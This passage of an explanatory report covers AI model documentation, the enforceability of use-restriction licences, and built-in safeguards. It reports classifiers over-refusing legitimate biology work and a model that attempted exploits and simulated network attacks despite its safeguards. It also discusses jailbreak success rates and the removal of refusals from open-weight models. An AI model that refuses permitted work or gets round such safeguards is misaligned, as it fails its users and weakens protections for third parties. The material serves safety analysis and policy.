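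Even if the cards caused the entire 29% rise in downloads, that rise would measure popularity. Some of the extra users may have chosen the model because the card showed that it suited their needs, which is one purpose of a card. But more downloads also mean more users, including people who misuse the model. If use rises by 29%, the card has to reduce harm per user by about 22% to keep total harm from rising (1 − 1/1.29 ≈ 0.22). Liang and colleagues did not measure harm per user.

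The closest thing to an outcome study is about outside audits, not developers' own documents. Crisan and colleagues cite earlier research in which public audits reduced bias at the targeted companies, compared with other companies. Outsiders had measured the problem and published the results.

A company that hosts a model could test a warning much more directly. A voice-cloning service, for example, could show a warning about consent to a random half of its new customers and compare the number of confirmed abuse cases in each half. It would have to look for abuse in the same way in both groups and wait long enough for victims to come forward. This would be much harder for open-weight models, because the developer can't see what people do with their copies.

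### A worked example with invented numbers

Until someone runs such a test, we can work out what would have to be true for a warning to prevent more harm than a safeguard. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose 1,000 customers of a voice-cloning service are each about to make one harmful clone. Of these, 900 are careless, such as people planning a prank on a colleague, and 100 are malicious, such as fraudsters. A warning persuades 40% of the careless customers to stop, but only 1% of the malicious ones. If the service instead uses a classifier that blocks scripts resembling known scams, it stops 60% of the malicious customers but only 10% of the careless ones, because most pranks don't look like fraud.

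The warning prevents 0.40 × 900 + 0.01 × 100 = 361 harmful clones. The classifier prevents 0.10 × 900 + 0.60 × 100 = 150. If every clone is equally harmful, the warning prevents more than twice as much harm as the classifier.

If a malicious clone instead does ten times as much harm as a careless one, and a careless clone counts as one unit of harm, the total potential harm is 900 + 1,000 = 1,900 units. The warning then prevents 370 units and the classifier prevents 690.

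| Measure | Clones prevented (of 1,000) | Harm prevented if a malicious clone counts ten times (of 1,900 units) |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 361 | 370 |
| Classifier only | 150 | 690 |
| Both | 474 | 1,018 |

The two measures prevent equal harm when a malicious clone is about 4.6 times as harmful as a careless one, and the classifier prevents more when the ratio is higher. A ransom call that costs a family its savings is probably well over 4.6 times as harmful as most office pranks.

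In this example, the warning could prevent more harm than the classifier only because the classifier misses most careless customers. Requiring a recording of the speaker's consent would stop many pranks as well as many frauds. If this requirement stopped at least 40% of careless customers and more than 1% of malicious ones, it would prevent more harm than the warning, regardless of the mix of customers or how harmful each clone was.

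The last row of the table is based on the assumption that the classifier catches the same share of people whether or not they have seen the warning. On that assumption, adding the warning to the classifier prevents another 324 clones, nearly all of them careless, while adding the classifier to the warning prevents another 113, more than half of them malicious.

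## Can a use restriction be enforced?

A company that hosts its model can enforce a use restriction by closing the account of anyone it catches breaking the rules. Developers of open-weight models have barely tried to enforce theirs. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, a review of US law, Henderson and Lemley (2024) say they know of no developer that has gone to court to enforce a ban on harmful uses, "even in the face of clear evidence of downstream misuse".

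A use restriction can stop someone who would rather ignore it only if that person knows about it and is legally bound by it, and someone else notices the breach and can act on it. A company that hosts its model can largely do without the legal condition, because it can refuse to serve a customer without going to court. A developer that releases open weights needs all four conditions to hold, usually without knowing who has the model.

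### Notice and agreement

Very few users read the terms of AI services, and fewer still understand their legal implications, according to *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026). Most US courts still hold people to online terms they haven't read, as long as the site gave them reasonable notice. Requiring users to click a button to accept the terms is the safest method. A link they can ignore is weaker, and courts have often refused to enforce terms behind an inconspicuous link.

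The large companies can meet this standard easily. When Henderson and Lemley checked in 2024, Anthropic made people accept its terms to open an account, and ChatGPT's home page had a visible link to its terms. Meta and Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, required a click before anyone could download their models from the official pages. Hugging Face lets anyone who uploads a model require the same. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) gives the example of StarCoder, a code-writing model whose users had to accept the licence and share their contact details before downloading it.

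These arrangements cover only the official copy. People regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing. Henderson and Lemley found a page on Hugging Face where visitors could use a Stable Diffusion model without seeing any terms.

Many developers give users no notice of use restrictions. Of the 500 popular open-weight models that Chae and colleagues examined, 425 (85.0%) had an explicit licence, but only 106 (21.2%) referred to an acceptable use policy. Chae and colleagues didn't count Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. If Alibaba had added one sentence to the card of each of the 96 Qwen models in the sample (19.2%), the number of models referring to a policy would have nearly doubled, to 202.

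### Copyright licences and contracts

A developer can restrict a model's use through a copyright licence or a contract, and the difference matters most once copies circulate.

Copyright applies to everyone. Copying a protected work without permission is infringement, so the owner can permit copying on certain conditions and sue anyone who breaks them. Open-source licences rely on this, and a US appeals court confirmed in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) that their terms can be enforceable conditions.

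A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose a student accepts a developer's terms, downloads a model, and posts a copy on another site without the terms. The developer may have a claim against the student, but the people who download that copy never agreed to the terms.

Enforcing a use restriction therefore depends largely on whether anyone owns copyright in a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Henderson and Lemley think US law probably doesn't protect weights, for two reasons. Copyright requires a human author, and although engineers choose the data and the training method, an automated process sets the numbers. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and the weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

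Copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't read it. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are different, because object code is mostly a translation of a program that somebody wrote, and nobody writes weights. Henderson and Lemley also doubt that a developer could claim the weights as a compilation of its training data, since most developers don't own that data and collecting everything available on the internet takes little creative selection. The software that runs the model probably qualifies for copyright, but users can easily switch to another program.

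This is a prediction about what courts will decide. Chae and colleagues (2026) also thought copyright was unlikely to cover weights, but found no settled precedent. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports that there is still no consensus on how traditional open-source principles apply to weights.

Without copyright, a developer has to rely on contract law, and there it runs into a doctrine called preemption. Federal copyright law overrides claims under state law that would amount to copyright by another name, and contracts are a matter of state law. US appeals courts disagree about how far this goes:

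- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that a simple contract between two parties isn't equivalent to copyright, so a court can enforce it. Several other circuits follow this approach.
- In 2022, the Second Circuit rejected a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, that Google had copied its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court decided that it was really trying to control copying.

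A developer that sued over the copying of weights it doesn't own could find itself in Genius's position.

Bans on harmful uses are more likely to be enforceable than most other terms. A rule against impersonating real people concerns privacy rather than copying, so a court may well treat it as separate from a copyright claim. Henderson and Lemley expect such narrow, specific rules to do best. They expect the worst results for terms that forbid customers from training a competing model on the output, because these look most like an attempt to create a private copyright.

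Even a developer that won its case might not gain much. It would have to show its own losses from the breach, which is hard when most of the harm falls on someone else and the developer has disclaimed ownership of the model's output.

Anti-hacking law is unlikely to make use restrictions enforceable. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people with lawful access to a computer system don't break the federal hacking statute just by using that access in a forbidden way. Henderson and Lemley apply this to someone who downloads an image generator, removes its filter and makes sexual images of a real person. That person may be breaking other laws but probably hasn't hacked the model, because the developer gave them all of it.

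### Use policies that contradict the licence

Some developers publish a list of forbidden uses and then release the model under a licence that permits those uses. Chae and colleagues found that 307 of the 500 models they examined (61.4%) had permissive licences, most often Apache 2.0. Apache 2.0 requires anyone who redistributes the work to keep the copyright notices, among other conditions, but it doesn't prohibit harmful uses. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, doesn't approve licences that exclude particular fields of activity.

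Qwen is the largest example. Alibaba's usage policy covers deception, illegal activity and certain high-risk uses, and violators face warnings and removal. But nearly all the Qwen models in the sample had the Apache 2.0 licence, and the rest had the MIT licence. Someone who downloads a model and breaks the policy can point to the licence as permission. Warnings and removal make sense for customers on Alibaba's servers, but they have little effect on someone with a copy on a laptop. Microsoft's VibeVoice has the same problem, since it has an MIT licence and a list of out-of-scope uses.

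A developer can avoid the contradiction by making the policy part of the licence. Meta does this with its Llama models, and 17.8% of the models in the sample had a custom licence of this kind. Another 3.4% were Google's Gemma models, whose terms of use incorporate a separate policy.

It can still be hard to work out which terms apply. DeepSeek's own licence for some of its models includes use restrictions. Its distilled models, smaller models trained on a larger one's output, come under both the MIT licence and the licence of whichever model DeepSeek started from.

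### Responsible AI licences

The licence for BLOOM, a multilingual large language model, shows how a RAIL is meant to solve these problems. Anyone may modify the model and build on it, but the licence forbids using it to break the law, harass people, spread verifiably false information, or predict whether someone will commit a crime, among other things.

These licences spread quickly at first. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) found that the share of licensed models on Hugging Face using RAILs rose from 1% in September 2022 to 10% in January 2023 and 24.0% in January 2024, when 41,700 models used them. Much of the growth came from image generators, after Stable Diffusion adopted such a licence. RAILs ranked second by number of models but only fourth by downloads, so the most popular models tended to use other licences.

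The share has since fallen. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, put it at 12.1% of nearly 650,000 licensed models, compared with 61.5% for open-source licences. RAILs therefore covered about 79,000 models, nearly double the earlier number, although their share had halved. The comparison is rough because the two counts may have defined the category differently.

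The rules overlap a good deal. For the 2024 paper, McDuff and colleagues sorted 77 clauses from seven licences into 22 types and found that almost all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. Nearly every clause simply prohibited a use. One of the four developers they interviewed said that licensing was "not our expertise", which helps explain why people borrow each other's wording. McDuff and colleagues recommend standard clauses that developers can select from a menu, and their online tool for doing so produced more than 300 licences in its first 14 months.

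Companies' acceptable use policies vary more. Chae and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kevin Klyman, which found that developers prohibit substantially different uses and aren't open about how they enforce their policies. For example, DeepSeek's licence forbids military use, while Gemma's policy forbids sexually explicit content. Klyman also objected that private companies write these rules alone. He argued that restrictions on conduct are defensible only if they are clear, predictable and proportionate, and if society broadly agrees that the conduct is wrong.

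### Restrictions that disappear along the way

A RAIL depends on each developer in a chain passing the terms to the next one. To find out how often this happens, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, searched Python code on GitHub for the names of 9,112 popular Hugging Face models. They then analysed the code to exclude projects that mentioned a model without running it, which left 136,375 projects that used 6,999 models. They compared each model's licence with the licences in the files of every project that used it.

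Jewitt and colleagues examined about 362,000 pairings across all kinds of licence and classified 35.5% as conflicts. In 85% of those conflicts, a permissive licence had replaced an AI-specific one, the category that includes RAILs. Only 0.4% of the pairings that started with an AI-specific licence ended with one, and most of the rest ended with a permissive licence.

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. Jewitt and colleagues repeated the calculation and got 1.1% with rules from an earlier study and 3.2% with rules from an EU licensing tool. Both sets of rules were designed for ordinary software and mostly omit use restrictions, so they probably understate the problem. But the rules Jewitt and colleagues wrote themselves may overstate it. A project can have an MIT licence for its own code and fetch the model from Hugging Face, where the original terms are still in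 place. In that case the developer may not have violated any licence.

A missing licence also doesn't show that anyone misused a model. The study is better evidence that users may not learn of the restrictions. A person who installs one of these applications will see a permissive licence, if they look at all, and probably won't check the model's page for another. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that developers choose permissive licences out of habit, convenience and limited knowledge of licensing. They estimate that 86.4% of the conflicts would go away if developers chose a different licence for the application, so software that flagged the problem could restore many of the missing terms.

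Restrictions also disappear when developers turn one model into another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced families of related models on Hugging Face and found that licences tended to drift towards permissive and copyleft terms (copyleft licences require modified versions to stay open). Developers often replace the Gemma licence, for example, even though it requires anyone who shares a modified version to include a copy of the agreement. The paper concludes that commercial and social pressure towards openness outweighs developers' fear of legal action.

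### Detecting a breach and acting on it

In January 2024, OpenAI banned a developer that had used its model to build a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a candidate for US president, and cited its usage policies. The company didn't need to prove a breach of contract or show any damage. It has also reported finding foreign influence campaigns among its users.

But to enforce a restriction, a company has to look for breaches, and Henderson and Lemley point out that outsiders can't tell how thoroughly any company does this. Close monitoring means reading conversations that may be confidential. Companies also seem to give some rules little attention. Their terms restricted the use of their models for medical, legal and financial advice, for instance, but the models readily answered such requests. A ban is also a weak penalty for someone who can open another account under a different name or who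 doesn't need an account at all. In October 2024, for example, people could use a version of ChatGPT without logging in.

Developers of open-weight models can't monitor their users. In their 2025 paper, McDuff and colleagues describe tools for tracking compliance as "severely lacking". Existing software can scan a project's code and detect that it uses a model with a RAIL, but it can't easily determine what the project uses the model for, because the same few lines of code could produce a bedtime story or a fake news article. McDuff and colleagues hope that watermarks and model fingerprints will eventually help. They also suggest public forums where people can report violations.

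Sometimes nobody enforces a licence even when the breach is obvious. Stable Diffusion's terms forbid harassment and other harm to people, which would cover sexual images made without the subject's consent. People have used modified versions to make such images on a large scale. Henderson and Lemley call this a perfect test case, but they found no lawsuit by a developer. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used open models to make these images. The suit relied on a California statute, so it didn't depend on whether the models' licences were enforceable.

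Cost is part of the reason developers don't sue, though companies of this size can afford lawyers. Henderson and Lemley suggest that suing also carries legal risks for developers. Many trained their models on material copied from websites, possibly in breach of those sites' terms. If an AI company persuaded a court to enforce its own terms strictly, the websites could use that precedent against it. If it lost, every other developer's terms would look weaker.

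Developers can also ask a website to take a model down. In March 2023, Meta began sending copyright notices to GitHub and others about unofficial copies of its first Llama model. It eventually gave up because the copies kept spreading and people began to contest the notices. Such notices assert copyright in the material, so they have the same weakness as a copyright lawsuit.

A hosting platform can act more freely than the developer because it can remove a model under its own rules without proving who owns it. Chae and colleagues want platforms to remove, restrict or stop listing models that people repeatedly misuse. This would make a harmful model harder to find, which probably matters most for casual users, but it wouldn't affect copies people already have.

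Microsoft released the language model WizardLM 2 in April 2024 under the Apache 2.0 licence, but soon deleted it from Hugging Face because nobody had tested it for toxic output. By then other people had downloaded and reshared it. Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses*, point out that Microsoft couldn't withdraw the licence, since open-source licences are traditionally irrevocable.

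Gagnon and colleagues propose a new type of licence that developers could change later. In their example, a developer releases a model that analyses how people move, to help prevent workplace accidents. If the developer learned that someone was using the model for mass surveillance, it could prohibit that use, and all users would have 30 days to comply. It could also require everyone to switch to a corrected version, or revoke the licence. The developer would have to act in good faith and treat all users alike, so it couldn't use this power against a competitor or to start charging fees.

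The proposal would give law-abiding companies a clear instruction to stop. But each person who had shared the model would have to pass on the notice, and other restrictions get lost in the same way. Gagnon and colleagues accept that changing the licence files alone probably wouldn't reach everyone. And if copyright doesn't cover weights, people may not need the licence, so revoking it wouldn't oblige them to stop.

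California law nevertheless requires revocation in some cases. The state's AI Transparency Act requires some developers to put hidden marks in AI-generated content. If they license the system, the contract must require the licensee to keep the marking feature. A developer that learns a licensee has disabled it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Henderson and Lemley doubt that revoking a licence will achieve much for open-weight models unless someone is prepared to enforce the revocation.

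### The case for restrictions anyway

Most businesses don't want to find out in court whether a clause is valid. If a hospital's lawyers notice that a model's licence bans medical advice, the hospital will probably choose a different model, even if the clause's validity is doubtful. Individuals may also comply. Henderson and Lemley cite research by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel they should keep to a contract even if the law wouldn't enforce it.

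A developer may also know about dangers that a legislature doesn't. McDuff and colleagues (2024) give the example of a translation system that makes frequent mistakes, which may be fine for a tourist but dangerous for medical or legal documents. A general law about translation software couldn't easily make that distinction for each product. Restrictions can also take effect while lawmakers are still debating, and they can cover things the US government can't constitutionally ban, such as some hate speech.

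Published rules also make it easier to justify a ban or a removal. A company that closes an account can point to a rule the customer accepted, and the customer can check whether the rule covers what they did. Companies can also cite their terms in their defence when somebody sues them.

These benefits come mostly from people who are willing to comply, and so do many of the drawbacks. The terms of Meta's Llama 3.2 forbid users to get around its safety measures and make no exception for research. Safety researchers have complained that clauses like this discourage them from testing models. A careful academic who might have found and reported a weakness may decide not to look because of a clause that a fraudster will ignore.

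A long list of prohibitions can also give regulators a false sense of security. When a US agency asked in 2024 whether open models could threaten people's rights and safety in areas such as health care and criminal justice, Meta mentioned the high-risk uses that its Llama 2 policy prohibited. Henderson and Lemley advise policymakers to be sceptical of such answers. They would rather have legislatures ban the harmful uses directly and developers put more effort into technical safeguards.

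Chae and colleagues think that restrictions are worth repairing. They propose three layers that would refer to one another:

- The safety card reports test results and failures.
- A standard acceptable use policy states which uses are off limits.
- A licence designed for open-weight models makes the policy legally binding.

The licence adapts Apache 2.0 to refer to models and outputs instead of source code, and to cover legal rights besides copyright. It also specifies whether people may train other models on the output, adds a section on data, and attaches the use policy.

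This would resolve the contradiction in Qwen's terms, and people who download the official copy would be more likely to see the policy. It wouldn't bind someone who gets the weights from a third party without any terms, unless a court decides that the developer owns enforceable rights in the weights. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that lawsuits would be difficult, and would rely more on making users acknowledge the safety information before downloading, encouraging people to report misuse, and giving well-documented models more prominence on hosting sites. They suggest testing whether any of this works by comparing how often people misuse models with more and less complete terms and documentation, but warn that it would be hard to prove that the terms and documentation caused the difference.

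## What do built-in safeguards prevent, and where do they fail?

The best safeguards on hosted models block more than 95% of the attacks in their developers' own tests. Safeguards for open-weight models are weaker, and no safeguard can detect whether a harmless-looking request comes from someone using the model in a setting where it shouldn't be used.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review with contributions from more than 100 experts, calls the available safeguards useful but imperfect. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that developers still can't fully prevent models from doing even well-known, openly harmful things, such as giving instructions for a crime. Attacks succeed less often than they used to, but their success rate "remains relatively high". Bengio and colleagues also found little evidence on how well safeguards work across the many ways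 people use AI outside tests.

| Safeguard | What it limits | Does it survive the release of weights? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | What the model knows | Largely | Loss of useful knowledge |
| Trained refusals | Requests the model recognises as harmful | Only weakly | Refusals of harmless requests |
| Classifiers | Harmful requests and outputs | No, unless the next developer runs one | False alarms, computing, some privacy |
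| Identity and consent checks | Who can use a capability | No | Delay and exclusion |
| Withheld component | Uses that need the missing part | Yes, until someone replaces the part | Loss of the feature for everyone |
| Watermarks | Passing off AI output as genuine | Often not | Someone has to run a detector |

### Filtering the training data

A model that never learned something dangerous can't reveal it from memory. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed most of the biology that could help someone make a weapon. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens.

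The filter first flagged any document containing at least two keywords from a list. In the main phase of training, O'Brien and colleagues removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the total. In a shorter final phase, they compared this approach with one in which a small classifier restored flagged documents it classified as harmless, which reduced the share removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

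O'Brien and colleagues then gave the models multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model can score 46% on the standard version of this test by always picking the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format. They lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects.

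The filtered models also resisted substantially when O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge with 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards added after the main training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The researchers don't think computing costs would stop a determined attacker from going further, but finding good training text might. The collection they used, along with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to create.

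Filtering didn't stop the models from using dangerous information that someone supplied. When O'Brien and colleagues attached a research abstract containing the answer to each question, the filtered models did well. A model with a search tool could find such information itself, although a person with the same tool could find it without the model. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous topics, helped, but none of the combinations of safeguards the researchers tested withstood every attack.

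Filtering also seems to do little about toxic language. Other researchers had found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in relatively few documents, but not for general tendencies such as abusiveness, which require no special knowledge. Their models were small, were not trained as chatbots and were weaker than other open models of similar size, so the results may not carry over to the most capable models.

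Moonshot, a Chinese company, has since tried filtering on a model more than 400 times as large. Before it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, with plans to publish the weights by 4 November, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training text. It also removed such material from the practice environments in which the model learns by trial and error, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on Reuters reporting. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

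| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model kept more than four-fifths of the improvement over Kimi K3 (47.7 of 57.2 percentage points), so it is still much better at hacking than the model it replaced.

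Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology because it depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Moonshot also argues that open models help organisations check their own software for weaknesses, so removing hacking skill entirely would make defenders' work harder.

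Moonshot's stated goal was the modest one of not releasing open weights that would raise the limit of what freely available models can do in cyberattacks. It succeeded on its own test, since DeepSeek's model scored higher. This argument is about marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what already exists. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up. If every developer aims to stay just below the most dangerous open model, a single less careful release raises the limit for all of them.

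### Trained refusals

Refusal training needs no separate system to screen each request, but it works poorly against people who know how to get around it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reported in February 2025 that, in tests, Claude's training alone blocked only 14% of advanced jailbreak attempts, which are requests phrased or structured to get past a model's safeguards. These attempts were deliberately difficult, so the figure is weak evidence of how often Claude refused plain harmful requests.

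Developers collect successful jailbreaks and train the next version of the model to resist them. But they can only train against failures they know about, and attackers keep finding new ones. Bengio and colleagues cite a crowdsourcing project that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Models can also be less reliable at refusing harmful requests in languages with little training data, including many spoken in the Global South.

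Some models barely refuse. The British and American government testing institutes evaluated Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot released its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it well below the strongest recent models at hacking. Forkast reported that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for leading US models, and it finished the attack in one of ten tries. Its main limitation was a lack of skill, and Moonshot's own test suggests that K3.1 Pro is far more skilled.

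### Classifiers on requests and outputs

A classifier is a separate check, so an attacker has to get past both the model's refusals and the classifier. When Anthropic added classifiers to Claude in the 2025 test, the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%.

The first version increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on its successor, acknowledges that these drawbacks limited its practical use. In the newer system, a detector that needs little computing power monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation. It sends anything suspicious to a stronger classifier, which examines the request and the answer together. The detector can be oversensitive because its alarms lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

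| | First version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Result of attacks | 4.4% of advanced attempts succeeded | One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |

The newer figures come from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, and the refusal rate is from a month of real use. Overhead has clearly improved, but the two attack results aren't directly comparable. The first is the success rate of a set of difficult attacks in an automated test. The second is the number of serious weaknesses that people found in 1,700 hours of trying, and many of their attempts may have been poor.

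A low success rate per attempt can still be too high if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.956²⁰). In practice, attempts aren't independent, and a company that hosts its model can notice the failures and close the account. Anthropic says it probably can't prevent every jailbreak, and aims to make them take enough time and effort that it can catch them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

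Even an accurate classifier can block more harmless requests than harmful ones, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, and its classifier catches 95 of the harmful ones. (These numbers are invented.) At a false-refusal rate of 0.38%, it also blocks 3,800 harmless requests, so only about 2% of the blocked requests are harmful. At 0.05%, it blocks 500 harmless requests, and the harmful share rises to 16%.

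This is a good reason not to close an account after a single alarm. Anthropic chose a milder response for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Flagged requests go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so users get a weaker answer instead of none.

Fable 5 also shows how much the number of false alarms depends on how broadly a company blocks requests. Anthropic's classifiers for earlier models covered a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but for Fable 5 the company initially blocked almost all biology and a wide range of cybersecurity work. The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the model was nearly useless to biologists. Two months later, a retrained classifier reduced the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Questions about symptoms and lab results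 now mostly get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design don't.

Even better classifiers may never fully separate beneficial biology research from harmful research, because the same work can serve either purpose. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by studying a toxic component of snake venom. Anthropic accepted that its classifiers would flag some legitimate work because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

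False alarms can also fall because the rules change. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says programmers using its coding tool can expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of the reduction came from letting the model search for software vulnerabilities, which the company had previously restricted.

Outside testers found Fable 5's classifiers hard to bypass. One organisation sent single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. A public contest lasting more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many different requests. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

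*Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's systems blocked a user's request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes severe fever and pain, to change how it spreads and evades the immune system. A grant application looks like ordinary academic paperwork, so a filter that searched only for obvious weapons questions could easily have missed it.

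Monitoring also reduces privacy. For Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring business customers to let it keep their conversations for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. After customers objected, Anthropic developed a system that stores the data on infrastructure the customer controls.

A classifier protects only the traffic it screens, so a low jailbreak rate in testing is irrelevant to conversations that bypass it. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.

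### Identity and consent checks

An identity check lets a company offer a dangerous capability to some people but not everyone. Anthropic offers Mythos, the less restricted version of Fable, through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. A vaccine researcher whose questions would trigger Fable's classifiers can therefore, in principle, still get help from Mythos.

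Limiting access to vetted users excludes legitimate users who don't qualify and makes others wait. When Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.1, it was available only to a set of US organisations, which excluded researchers in most of the world. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, access is still limited to vetted organisations. Vetting also can't prevent misuse by an approved person or by someone who steals their login, so the company still needs to monitor how people use the model.

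Consent checks protect third parties, such as the person whose voice someone wants to clone. But requiring a recorded statement of consent can exclude people with good reasons for cloning a voice, such as someone who has lost the ability to speak and wants to recreate their own voice from old recordings.

Neither kind of check survives the release of weights, because a downloaded model runs without asking anyone's permission.

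### Withheld components

Withholding a component, as Microsoft did with one part of a voice model, also works for open-weight models because the release doesn't include the component. It fails if people can build a replacement or find an earlier copy. It also takes the feature away from people who would have used it responsibly.

As a compromise, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting a model could filter hazardous biology out of it and keep that information in a separate database that only trusted users can consult. They found that a filtered model can still use hazardous information it is given, which is a weakness of filtering but would be an advantage in this setup.

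Developers can also withhold a whole model temporarily. In a staged release, they give it to progressively larger groups to find problems while relatively few people have access. This delays the benefits, and developers can't return to an earlier stage once the weights are public.

### Watermarks

Watermarks are slight patterns in an image's pixels, a recording's sound waves or a text's word choice. They can help an investigator trace a fake or a website label it, but they don't block anything. Bengio and colleagues consider them useful but note that people can remove or forge them.

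Since a watermark is usually imperceptible, it helps only someone who runs the right detector. Anthropic now watermarks text from Fable 5.1 because it signed an EU code of practice on AI-generated content. It says the mark doesn't noticeably affect quality and contains no information about the user. The detector was initially available only to certain organisations, such as regulators, news media and fact-checkers. Similarly, a watermark in a cloned voice wouldn't help a parent who receives a ransom call and has no detector. An audible notice would be more useful, but the caller would want to cut it out.

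Open-weight models make watermarking harder. The usual method adds the watermark as the model generates text, and people who run the model themselves can skip that step. Partnership on AI's 2024 *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* described building a watermark into a language model's weights as technically infeasible.

### After the weights are public

People can weaken or remove many of the safeguards in an open-weight model after its release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that thousands of altered models are available on Hugging Face. A developer therefore has to judge how dangerous the model would be without its refusals. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI did this by training versions to perform malicious tasks. It concluded that these versions weren't substantially more dangerous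 than models people could already get.

Other organisations can add some protection later. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, gives the example of sexual images made without the subject's consent. The original developer can screen the training data, companies that adapt the model can add filters, hosting sites can remove versions made to produce such images, and social media platforms can limit their spread. Meta has published a classifier called Llama Guard that anyone can add to an application. These later protections don't affect a person who runs the model privately and doesn't want a filter, but they can protect the customers of a company that wants one.

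*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research showing that developers can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they adapt the model to their own needs, and that standard tests often miss the change. To notice it, they need test results from before the adaptation, either from the original developer's documentation or from their own tests.

### Harms that depend on the setting

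Filters and refusals work best when the harm is visible in the request or the answer, but often it isn't. Partnership on AI distinguishes deliberate misuse from reckless use by misguided or uninformed people, and recommends documentation to address reckless use.

Suppose a company builds a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays and tests it thoroughly on adults. A children's hospital then starts using it. The doctors have good intentions, the images are ordinary X-rays, and the model does what its developer built it to do, so a classifier for harmful requests would not flag anything. The danger is that nobody knows how often the model is wrong about children, and the hospital can't find out from the model's answers alone.

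If a model that reads X-rays was tested only on adults, its developer could add a check that rejects X-rays of anyone under 18, provided the software receives the patient's age. But the developer would first need to know that the tests covered only adults, and it couldn't add a check for every difference between the tests and a hospital that might matter. The hospital might have older scanners, for example, or patients with a disease that was rare where the developer ran its tests. If the developer states which patients and machines the tests covered, the hospital can compare them with its own, and then test the model on its own patients before relying on it.

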